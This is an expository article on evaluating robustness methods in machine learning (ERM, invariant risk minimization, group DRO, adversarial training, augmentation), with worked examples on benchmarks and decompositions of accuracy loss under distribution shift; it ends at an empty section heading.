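# Measuring progress in robustness research when methods rest on different assumptions

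## What robustness methods promise and how they are tested

Robustness research in machine learning tries to keep a trained model accurate when the data change. Much of it concerns image classifiers. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports one of their best-known failures. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another the most specific animal label was "mammal". The likely explanation is that most cow photographs contain grass, so a model can do well in training by treating grass as evidence of a cow.

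A few unusual pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and from nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones, although the species were the same and their overall mix was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the relative gap grew slightly, so the scenery around the animal probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Lighting and camera angle also vary between locations, and some background remains inside the crop.

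Each camera location is a *domain*, which is a source of data with its own distribution. A hospital or a drawing style can also be a domain, and some papers say "environment" instead. *Distribution shift* means any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data, here about 81%, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data from a shifted distribution, here about 59%. *Domain generalization* means training on several domains in order to predict well on one not seen in training.

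Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools all the training data and adjusts the model until its average error on them is as small as possible. ERM is the usual baseline in robustness papers. The case for it assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If the shape of a cow and the grass under it both predict the label "cow", nothing in the procedure favours the shape. The link between grass and "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, meaning one that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

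### Three families of methods

Invariance methods, usually motivated by causality, target spurious correlations directly. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine two collections of cow and camel photographs from different countries. Green pasture appears behind 80% of the cows in one collection and 90% in the other. Grass predicts "cow" in both, but with varying strength, whereas the animal's shape should predict the label equally well everywhere. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), therefore penalizes a model for using features whose relation to the label differs between training domains. IRM needs the training data to be separated by domain, and the common practice of shuffling all the data together destroys that information.

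Adversarial training started from a different worry, that someone might alter the input on purpose. Changes too small for a human to notice can flip a classifier's prediction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first specify which alterations the attacker may make. During training, they search for an allowed alteration of each image that causes a large error, then train on the altered image. The allowed alterations and what the attacker knows about the model together make up the *threat model*. The promised robustness covers only alterations in the allowed set, as far as the search can find them, and not changes of setting such as a cow on a beach.

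Data augmentation means training a model on transformed copies of the data, such as crops, mirror images and recoloured versions, on the assumption that the labels still hold. It began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a model memorizes accidental patterns in a limited training set, and only later became a robustness method in its own right. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe it as "feature removal", because randomly recolouring images, for example, makes colour less useful for predicting the label. Out-of-distribution accuracy should rise if the transformations cancel the correlations that vary between domains, though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this takes some luck.

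### Robust against what?

In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) found that people use "robust" to mean plain accuracy on a held-out test set, accuracy on modified inputs, generalization across domains, or resistance to attack. They call robustness a relative measure rather than an absolute one. In *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023) likewise say that a robustness study has to specify what the model is robust against.

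The rule matters because improving one kind of performance can worsen another. For example, in 2017 Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training, but it kept 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they ran. Whether that robustness is worth losing eight points of ordinary accuracy depends on whether anyone is going to attack the model.

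In practice the choice of test settles what "robust" means in a given paper. Five tests recur:

- **Colored MNIST**: handwritten digits in red or green, where colour predicts the label well in training and the link reverses in the test domain.
- **PACS**: 9,991 pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch); researchers train on three styles and test on the fourth.
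- **Waterbirds**: photographs of birds on artificial backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land in training, and an even split in the test data.
- **ImageNet-C**: pictures from the ImageNet photo collection under 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities.
- **Small-perturbation attacks on CIFAR-10**: small photographs in ten classes, where an attacker may shift every colour value slightly, commonly by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

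Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, made the PACS dataset because they thought existing domain generalization tests, which contained only photographs, were too easy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C partly because "robustness" had come to mean resistance to attack. ImageNet-C measures average performance over corruptions not tailored to the model, whereas an attack looks for the worst case, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

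### The four parts of a claim

Drenkow and colleagues separate the alteration, the design of the model and the evaluation. A slightly different split is more useful for judging a claimed improvement, with four parts: the set of changes the claim covers, the information used in training, the metric, and the baseline. The table lists these parts for one claim from each family. The augmentation example is *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020), a paper on adding restyled images to the training data.

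| Claim | Changes covered | Information used in training | Metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: Arjovsky and colleagues, Colored MNIST | A link between colour and label that varies between domains | Labels, and which of two domains each image belongs to | Accuracy in the test domain: 66.9% | ERM on the same data: 17.1% |
| Adversarial training: Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Any shift of each colour value by up to 8 | Labels, and the attacker's limit | Accuracy under a 20-step attack: 45.8% | Same architecture with ordinary training: 95.2% on unaltered images |
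| Augmentation: *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, PACS | A visual style absent from training | Labelled images in three styles, and restyled images | Mean accuracy over the four held-out styles: 85.3% for one variant | Results of earlier methods |

The information column is the easiest to skip. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained an ordinary ERM model on greyscale versions of Colored MNIST, and it scored 73.0% in the test domain, well above their own method. It had an unfair advantage, since whoever removed the colour already knew that colour was the misleading feature. The same step would badly hurt performance on a task that depends on colour, such as sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones. They rightly present the greyscale model as an oracle, not a competing method. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions themselves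 and ask anyone who does so to say it clearly, but they allow standard augmentation and other distortions.

The choice of baseline can change a result even more. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Waterbirds, studies group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). This method trains a model to minimize the loss of whichever group of examples currently has the highest loss. After a single pass through the data, group DRO got 86.0% on the hardest group of Waterbirds and ERM got 6.7%, a gap of 79 points. But ERM got 60.0% when trained to convergence with standard settings, and against that baseline group DRO's gain is 26 points. That is still large, and the paper reports both comparisons, but a reader who saw only the first would overestimate how much group DRO helps.

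### Average, worst-domain and worst-group accuracy

*Average accuracy* is ambiguous. On PACS, researchers usually measure accuracy on each held-out style and average the four numbers with equal weight, even though the styles differ a lot in size. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) gives 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. *Worst-domain accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any single domain. Here are the PACS results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained with ERM, next to the earlier published result they use for comparison. The column weighted by images is recalculated from the counts above.

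| PACS accuracy (%) | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Mean of domains | Weighted by images | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 88.1 | 78.0 | 97.8 | 79.1 | 85.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 |
| Earlier published result | 83.0 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 78.6 | 84.5 | 82.7 | 78.6 |

ERM scores 1.2 points higher than the other method on the mean and 0.6 points lower on the worst domain, so the ranking depends on the metric. Neither margin is strong evidence about the methods themselves, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used a larger network than most earlier work on PACS.

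An average can also hide where a gain comes from. *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports gains over pooled training of 11.41 points on sketches, 7.52 on art paintings and 3.52 on cartoons, with a small drop on photos. About half of the total improvement comes from sketches. Someone who needs a classifier for cartoons should expect a much smaller gain than for sketches.

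*Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup of test data where the model does worst. The groups usually combine a label with a suspect feature, so Waterbirds has four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background type. Unlike the held-out style in PACS, all four groups occur in training, though some are rare. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. ERM's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can be this high because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data. Misclassifying every image in the smallest group would lower the average by only about 1.2 points.

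### Two points more

Suppose a new paper reports 87.7% on PACS and its best rival has 85.7%. If the gain is even across the four styles, it amounts to about 200 of the 9,991 pictures, but an eight-point gain on sketches alone would raise the mean just as much. Two points is also roughly the difference between the two ways of averaging ERM's results in the table above, which use the same predictions. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM and eight alternatives under equal conditions in 2020, none of the alternatives beat ERM by more than one point on average over seven datasets, so a real two-point gain across that many datasets would have been notable. Papers claim progress on smaller gains. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), for instance, reports a 1.3-point gain over group DRO in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. To decide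 whether such a gain is progress, the reader has to work out whether it would remain if the rivals used the same network and were tuned with the same effort, and if the shift were different from the one in the benchmark.

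## Writing down what each method assumes

Whether a gain carries over to a different shift depends on what the method assumes about shifts. Papers often leave this assumption implicit, but a reader can usually infer it from the training objective.

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into two equally common classes, and each picture's shape and colour each point to one class. Shape points to the correct class in 75% of pictures in every domain. Colour points to the correct class in 90% of pictures in one training domain and 80% in the other, which is the same size. Within each class, a misleading shape is equally common whether or not the colour is misleading. (Arjovsky and colleagues used the same percentages in Colored MNIST, with the digit in place of shape.) The accuracies below assume unlimited data and perfect training.

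ERM pools the two domains, and colour is right in 85% of the pooled pictures. Shape and colour point to different classes in 32.5% of pictures, and colour is right in about 65% of those. So the rule with the fewest errors always follows colour. The same rule would also have the fewest errors on validation data from the training domains. ERM's accuracy in any test domain therefore equals the share of pictures in which colour agrees with the label, while a rule that follows shape stays at 75%.

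The ranking of the two rules flips at 75% agreement. If colour agrees with the label in 80% of test pictures, ERM leads by 5 points. At 70% it trails by 5, and at 10%, the figure in Colored MNIST's test domain, it trails by 65. Neither classifier changes between these tests, so the choice of test agreement determines which one wins. Real networks come fairly close to these numbers. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored about 7 points above the calculated 10%, and the greyscale model scored 2 points below the calculated 75%.

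### Why some assumption is unavoidable

In general, no method can tell from the unlabelled test pictures alone which feature to trust. If we swap all the labels in the test domain where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the colour rule's accuracy rises from 10% to 90% and the shape rule's falls from 75% to 25%, although the pictures are exactly the same. Someone who prefers the shape rule is therefore assuming that shape's link to the label, rather than colour's, will hold in the test domain. That assumption is reasonable when shape was equally reliable in both training domains.

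Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In *domain adaptation*, the learner gets unlabelled data from the test distribution as well as labelled training data, which makes the problem easier than domain generalization. Their proof uses two labelling functions that both match the labels on the training data but give opposite labels to every test point. Any classifier's error rates under the two functions therefore sum to 1, so a classifier that errs on 20% of the test data under one function errs on 80% under the other. For any learning algorithm, one of the two labellings therefore leads to an error of at least 50% in at least half of all training runs.

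The construction satisfies *covariate shift*, a common assumption that the distribution of inputs may change but the correct label for a given input does not. The assumption holds trivially here because no input occurs in both the training and the test data. Ben-David and colleagues consider two other assumptions: that the unlabelled training and test distributions are close (as measured with the class of classifiers under study), and that a single classifier in that class has low error on both. Together, these two are enough for successful adaptation, even with ERM and without covariate shift. Covariate shift with only one of them is not enough.

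They also show that *reweighting*, which gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the test inputs, can greatly reduce or greatly increase the test error. In their example, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test inputs all come from a short stretch at the right-hand end. Training labels are 1 everywhere except in a band just before that stretch, where they are 0. The classifier can only predict 1 to the left of a threshold and 0 to the right. ERM puts the threshold at the start of the band, so it predicts 0 for all test inputs. Reweighting concentrates on the final stretch and predicts 1 there. Compared with ERM, this cuts the test error from 100% to nearly zero if the test labels are 1, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% if they are 0. Nothing in the labelled training data or the unlabelled test data distinguishes the two cases.

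These are worst-case results, so they don't prove that robustness methods fail. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates the worst case with a world in which all cats become dogs overnight while the photographs stay the same, and people building classifiers don't need to plan for that. Ben-David and colleagues point out that adaptation clearly succeeds in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. But the results do mean that each success depends on some relation between training and test data, so a claim that one method is more robust than another is incomplete unless it states that relation.

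A true assumption may also be too weak. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives an example where a model fails on the test domain even though its features have the same distribution in both domains and its training error is low, conditions commonly hoped to be sufficient for success.

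### Invariant risk minimization

Write $R_e(f)$ for the average loss of a model $f$ in training domain $e$. With equally large domains, ERM minimizes the sum of these losses. IRM splits the model into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a classifier $w$ that uses them, and adds a constraint:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

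The constraint requires a single classifier to be the best possible one in every training domain, given the features. If the feature is colour, the best prediction gives 90% probability to the class that the colour indicates in the first domain and 80% in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. The same is true when shape and colour are used together. With shape alone, the best prediction gives 75% probability to the class that the shape indicates in both domains, and this is the most informative choice of features that meets the constraint.

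The constraint works here because the usual losses score predicted probabilities. If the loss counted only mistakes, "follow colour" would be the best use of colour in both domains, and IRM would rely on colour just as ERM does.

IRM assumes that a feature whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains will keep that relation in the test domain, so any relation that will change at test time must already vary between the training domains. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both training domains, the constraint would not have excluded it, and IRM would have done no better than ERM. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty, which can fail to find the invariant rule even when the assumption holds.

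Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, divide the factors behind an image into core factors, which determine the label, and non-core factors, such as background and pose. They assume that the processes producing the image and the label are the same in every domain, while the correlation between core and non-core factors may vary. Under that assumption, they prove that a model which ignores the non-core factors and reaches the lowest possible training loss is also optimal in a new domain, provided that every core factor found there also occurs in the training domain. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover kinds of shape that are missing from the training domain, even if the classifier is perfectly invariant.

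### Group distributionally robust optimization

As a formula, the objective of group DRO is

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss in group $g$. The loss on any mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. Group DRO therefore protects against every test distribution that only changes the groups' shares. It assumes that someone knows the groups and has labelled the training data with them, and that pictures within a group look the same at test time as in training.

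The scope of this guarantee depends on how the groups are chosen. If each combination of class and colour is a group, like the four bird and background pairings in Waterbirds, the colour rule gets 0% accuracy in the two groups where colour is misleading. The shape rule gets 75% in all four, and no rule has a higher worst-group accuracy. Reweighting these groups can make colour agree with class anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the guarantee covers the test with 10% agreement.

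Suppose instead that the groups are the two training domains. Mixing them only produces colour agreements between 80% and 90%, and the colour rule is better over that range. Group DRO therefore picks colour, and its accuracy in the 10% test is 10%. A paper that reports using "group DRO" without saying what the groups were leaves out most of the assumption.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also minimizes a worst case, but over alterations of each single input:

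$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in B} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one picture $x$ with label $y$, and $B$ is the set of allowed alterations. $B$ is usually a *norm ball*, the set of all alterations below a certain size. The label $y$ stays fixed inside the maximum, so the method assumes that no allowed alteration changes the correct label. It also assumes that the alterations at test time lie in $B$.

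Recolouring a picture changes it far more than adversarial training allows for. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) note in *CausalAdv* that drastic changes of style hardly ever occur within the norm-bounded attacks that most researchers study. Turning pure red into pure green means changing two of a pixel's three colour values by 255, while the usual limit is 8. A red picture stays plainly red under every allowed alteration, so adversarial training leaves the colour rule in place and accuracy in the 10% test is still 10%. The training could even strengthen the reliance on colour, since a solid colour probably survives small alterations better than the details of a shape.

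A larger ball doesn't solve this. With a limit of 128, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so the correct label can't be recovered. The first assumption therefore fails before the ball is large enough to contain full recolouring.

### Augmentation

Augmentation replaces the worst case with an average over random transformations $T$:

$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(Tx),\, y\big)\big].$$

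In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) state the basic condition that the true function from input to outcome must give the same value before and after the transformation. Their example is classifying cats and dogs, where rotating the picture doesn't change the correct label. Rotation can change the label of a handwritten digit, because half a turn makes a 6 into a 9.

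The transformations also have to cover the shift, and an augmentation that targets the right correlation can still have no effect if it is too weak. In the example, giving every picture a random colour makes colour useless for predicting the label, so the model relies on shape and scores 75% in every test. If the augmentation recolours only 20% of the training pictures, colour's agreement with the label in the pooled data drops from 85% to 78%. That is still above shape's 75%, so the most accurate rule still uses colour and test accuracy doesn't change. The model switches to shape only when the augmentation recolours more than about 29% of the pictures.

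Training a network on the wrong kind of shift can be worse than training it on none. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits shifted only vertically or only horizontally. Compared with a network trained only on centred digits, these networks did better on digits shifted in the same direction but worse on digits shifted in the other.

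Here is what each method achieves in the example when the columns give colour's agreement with the label in the test domain.

| Method | What it assumes will stay the same | 80% | 70% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | The whole distribution | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| IRM | The relation between the label and any feature that was stable across training domains | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Group DRO, groups by class and colour | The pictures within each group | 75 | 75 | 75 |
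| Group DRO, training domains as groups | The pictures within each domain | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Adversarial training, limit of 8 | The label, under small alterations | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Random recolouring | The label, under any change of colour | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Three methods reach 75% throughout, but they need different information. IRM needs a domain label for each picture, and Group DRO needs a colour annotation for each. Random recolouring needs neither, but like the greyscale model, it depends on someone knowing beforehand that colour was the nuisance.

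### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) use causal inference to make the condition on transformations more precise. They distinguish features that depend on the domain, such as the colours of a landscape, from features that depend on the label, such as an animal's shape. They assume that a hidden common cause links domain and label. For instance, the country where a photograph is taken affects both the animal and the scenery. An *intervention* sets one variable directly, which cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. Intervening on the scenery would mean, for example, taking a cow to a desert and photographing it there, which is rarely practical.

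Ilse and colleagues argue that augmentation can produce the same data without moving any cows. They write the picture as $x = f_X(h_d, h_y)$, where $h_d$ stands for the features that depend on the domain and $h_y$ for those that depend on the label. The transformation has to satisfy

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f_X(h_d, h_y)\big) = f_X\big(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\, h_y\big),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(h_d)$ denotes the intervention. Altering the finished picture must give the same result as altering the domain's features before anyone took the picture, with the label's features untouched. Random recolouring meets this condition in the example. Cropping usually wouldn't, since it can cut off part of the shape.

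They admit that the condition usually can't be checked in a real application. An augmentation may alter only some of the domain's features, or damage features that depend on the label. They expect it to help anyway if it removes more of the spurious link than of the useful signal. That is plausible but has to be tested case by case.

Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations automatically. For each candidate, they train a classifier to recognize which training domain a picture came from, and they keep the augmentation that makes this hardest, reasoning that a good augmentation destroys information about the domain. This criterion assumes that the domains differ visibly in the nuisance itself, as when hospitals' scanners produce lighter or darker images. The shape-and-colour example violates that assumption. Its two domains have the same mix of colours and the same mix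 of shapes, and differ only in how often shape and colour match, which is 70% of pictures in one and 65% in the other. The best possible domain classifier is therefore right only 52.5% of the time. Random recolouring lowers this to 50%, but so does scrambling the shapes, so the criterion can't distinguish the augmentation that removes the nuisance from the one that removes the signal.

### How causal direction decides which independence to enforce

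Many methods try to make predictions independent of a nuisance variable by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty can encourage predictions to be independent of the nuisance overall, or independent of it among examples with the same label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that these two conditions generally conflict and that the right choice depends on how the data were generated.

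They want a predictor to be *counterfactually invariant*, meaning that its prediction for an example would be the same if the nuisance had been different and all else equal. Nobody observes the same review written with two different sentiments, so no one can check this directly on ordinary data. What they derive instead is an independence that any such predictor must satisfy:

- If the label causes the input, predictions must be independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label. Their example is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, with genre as the nuisance. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text.
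- If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the nuisance, predictions must be independent of the nuisance overall. Here the example is predicting how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, with the review's sentiment as the nuisance. The text comes first and readers react to it.
- If the input causes the label but the link comes from how someone selected the data, the first condition applies again, as long as the link is purely spurious.

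In the film example, if fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, an accurate predictor should give romantic comedies higher ratings on average. Requiring independence overall would prevent this and discard information about the rating.

In the shape-and-colour example, shape and colour are unrelated within each class, so the shape rule satisfies the same-label condition. It violates the overall condition because it assigns a picture to the class its colour indicates 67.5% of the time. The most accurate rule that satisfies the overall condition has to randomize some of its predictions, and it gets about 59% on the training data. Because it cancels the correlation by partly predicting against colour, it would get about 79% in the 10% test, four points more than the shape rule. It would beat the shape rule whenever colour agrees with the label less than 25% of the time.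 A method with a mismatched assumption can therefore come first on a benchmark that reverses the spurious correlation, and its score would not reveal the mistake.

Veitch and colleagues' experiments with text classifiers mostly fit the theory. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to encode the nuisance. The models were trained to predict the review score, so the label caused the text. With the matching penalty, switching the nuisance changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels. With the mismatched penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and the models it made insensitive to the nuisance had very low accuracy on ordinary data. In another experiment, where the nuisance was the review's sentiment and the label again caused the text, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives. On a dataset of sentence pairs where words like "not" correlate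 with the label "contradiction", the matching penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy but slightly lowered overall accuracy, and the mismatched one brought no improvement over ordinary training.

This is good evidence that the choice of penalty matters, but all of it comes from text, one type of model, and tasks where the nuisance was known and measured. The derived condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy it and still react to the nuisance in individual cases.

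For images, researchers disagree about whether the picture causes the label or the reverse. Ilse and colleagues think the label causes the picture in most domain generalization problems, and they count this against IRM, which looks for causes of the label. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that human annotators look at the picture and then write down the label, so the recorded label is an effect of the picture. Both descriptions are true of a typical photo collection. It is probably more useful to establish how the nuisance became linked to the label, since the choice of penalty follows from that.

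### Extracting the assumption from a paper that doesn't state it

Ben-David and colleagues suggest that a good assumption should be one that an expert in the application can judge, that can be stated mathematically, and that is strong enough to yield a guarantee. In 2010, they thought very few assumptions in use met all three requirements. The following steps produce at least a version of each assumption that an expert can judge.

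1. Find the training objective and compare it with ERM's. A maximum gives the set of changes the method guards against, a constraint or penalty gives the quantity it holds equal, and an average over transformations gives the changes it treats as harmless.
2. List what the method uses that ERM doesn't, such as domain labels, group labels, a limit on alterations or a set of transformations. Each item encodes something that somebody already knew about the shift. For groups and domains, note exactly how the paper defines them.
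3. Complete this sentence: "The test data may differ from the training data in A, but B stays the same." For group DRO on Waterbirds, A is the share of each pairing of bird and background, and B is what the pictures within each pairing look like.
4. Check that the training data contain what the method needs. An invariance method needs the nuisance to vary in its relation to the label between training domains, group DRO needs examples in every group, and augmentation has to be strong enough to change which feature predicts best.
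5. If the method enforces an independence, work out whether it does so overall or among examples with the same label. Then look for the paper's account of how the nuisance became linked to the label, and see whether the two fit.
6. Describe a test set on which the method would lose to ERM. For the shape rule, it is any test domain where colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. If no such test set comes to mind, the sentence in step 3 is probably still too vague.
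7. Show the completed sentence to someone who knows where the data come from. A radiologist can't say whether a gradient penalty is appropriate, but can say whether a tumour looks the same on two hospitals' scanners.

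## Finding out which shift a test contains

Knowing what a method assumes isn't enough to interpret its score on a benchmark. The reader also needs to know what changed between the benchmark's training data and its test data. Write $p(x,y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in training, and $q(x,y)$ for the one in the test. Each of them factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

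The usual names for shifts say which factor changes.

- *Covariate shift*, which came up earlier: $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ doesn't. A new forest is darker than the old one, but a picture that showed a deer there would show a deer here too.
- *Label shift*: $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ doesn't. More patients have flu in winter, with the same symptoms as in summer.
- *Concept shift*: $p(y \mid x)$ changes. People with the same age and job are less likely to earn over $50,000 in one place than in another.

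These types overlap. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a cough. If 10% of all patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 31% chance of having it. If 30% have flu, the chance is 63%. So $p(y \mid x)$ has changed even though each group coughs as often as before, and correcting the model for the new flu rate is enough. This is a reason to check for label shift before concluding that the relation between input and label has changed in some deeper way.

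### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Most real tests contain a mixture of shifts, so the useful question is how much accuracy each one costs. Suppose a model meets easy and hard cases in these proportions:

| | Share in training | Error in training | Share in target | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Hard cases | 20% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| All cases | 100% | 10% | 100% | 26% |

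The model loses 16 points. If only the mix had changed, its error would have been 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20%. So 10 points come from the changed mix, and the other 6 from a changed relation between input and label among the hard cases.

Reweighting the training data towards hard cases, or using group DRO with easy and hard cases as its groups, could recover some of the 10 points, but only if the original model neglected the hard cases. If those cases are so blurred that no model gets below 30% error on them, no robustness method can recover any of the 10 points.

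Reweighting does nothing about the 6 points, because the training data contain only the old relation. Labelled target data would help, as would an extra input that explains the change. Invariance methods, augmentation and adversarial training could help only if the change fits the assumptions described in the previous section.

The split also depends on which change we calculate first. If we change the relation first and keep the training mix, the error rises only to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12%. The changed relation then accounts for 2 points and the mix for 14. Both calculations are correct, so a paper that reports such a split has to state which mix it used to measure the effect of the changed relation.

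### A decomposition for real data

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure the changed relation on a third mix, which favours inputs that are common in both training and target:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

There is a practical reason for this. An input that never occurs in training has no training error, so there is nothing to compare its target error with. Write $R_p(x)$ and $R_q(x)$ for the model's average loss on input $x$ under the training and target relations. The total change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

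$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_p]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p]}_{\text{more of the hard, familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[R_q-R_p]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_q]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}.$$

The procedure is as follows, with the numbers from the example.

1. Measure the model's loss on held-out training data and on labelled target data (10% and 26%).
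2. Train a second classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether an example comes from the training data or the target. Adjust its probabilities if the two samples differ in size.
3. Weight each training example by the probability that it came from the target. An easy case gets weight 1/3 and a hard case 3/4, which turns the 80:20 mix into 64:36. Weight each target example by the probability that it came from training, which gives the same 64:36 mix.
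4. Compute the weighted loss on each sample (14% and 17.6%).
5. Take the differences between neighbours in the sequence 10, 14, 17.6, 26. The terms are 4, 3.6 and 8.4 points.
6. Repeat the procedure on resampled data to get standard errors.

Cai and colleagues tested this on US census data with a known shift built in. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether a person is employed, and left education out of the inputs. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The changed relation accounted for 6.3 points of the drop in accuracy, with a standard error of about 1, and the other two terms accounted for 0.8 and 1.4 points. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

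Another model was trained only on people up to age 25 and tested on the general population. Rare or unseen inputs accounted for 17.2 points of the accuracy loss, and the changed relation for none. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a milder version, where young people were only overrepresented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Rare or unseen inputs still accounted for most of the loss there (5.2 points, against 2.0 for hard, familiar ones), so this term doesn't by itself show that new data is needed. Cai and colleagues call the division between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary.

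They also used the decomposition to find out why a method failed. *Domain-adversarial neural networks* (DANN) learn features whose distribution is hard to tell apart between training and target. On satellite pictures of land use, with training data from before 2013 and target data from 2016 onwards, DANN did no better than ERM:

| Loss of accuracy (points) | ERM | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More of the hard, familiar inputs | 2.8 | 0.3 |
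| Changed relation between features and label | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Rare or unseen inputs | 4.6 | 1.5 |

DANN removed most of the losses from shifted features, as its designers intended. But the features it learned had a less stable relation to the label, and the total loss hardly changed. Someone who saw only the final accuracies might conclude that DANN had no effect.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) divides a model's error by where the failure occurs. It checks whether the model fits the training domains, whether any classifier using the model's features could separate the classes in the test domains, whether one classifier could do so in the training and test domains together, and whether training found such a classifier. On Colored MNIST, most methods learned features that were invariant only across the training domains. On Camelyon17,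 a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, stronger invariance made the features less useful on unseen hospitals, so a stronger invariance penalty would not be a sensible fix there.

The method of Cai and colleagues compares only two distributions at a time, and it applies to average losses but not to worst-group accuracy. It also needs the two distributions to overlap. If all training pictures are photos and all target pictures are sketches, a classifier working from the raw pictures can separate them perfectly, so there is no shared mix to measure on.

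### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

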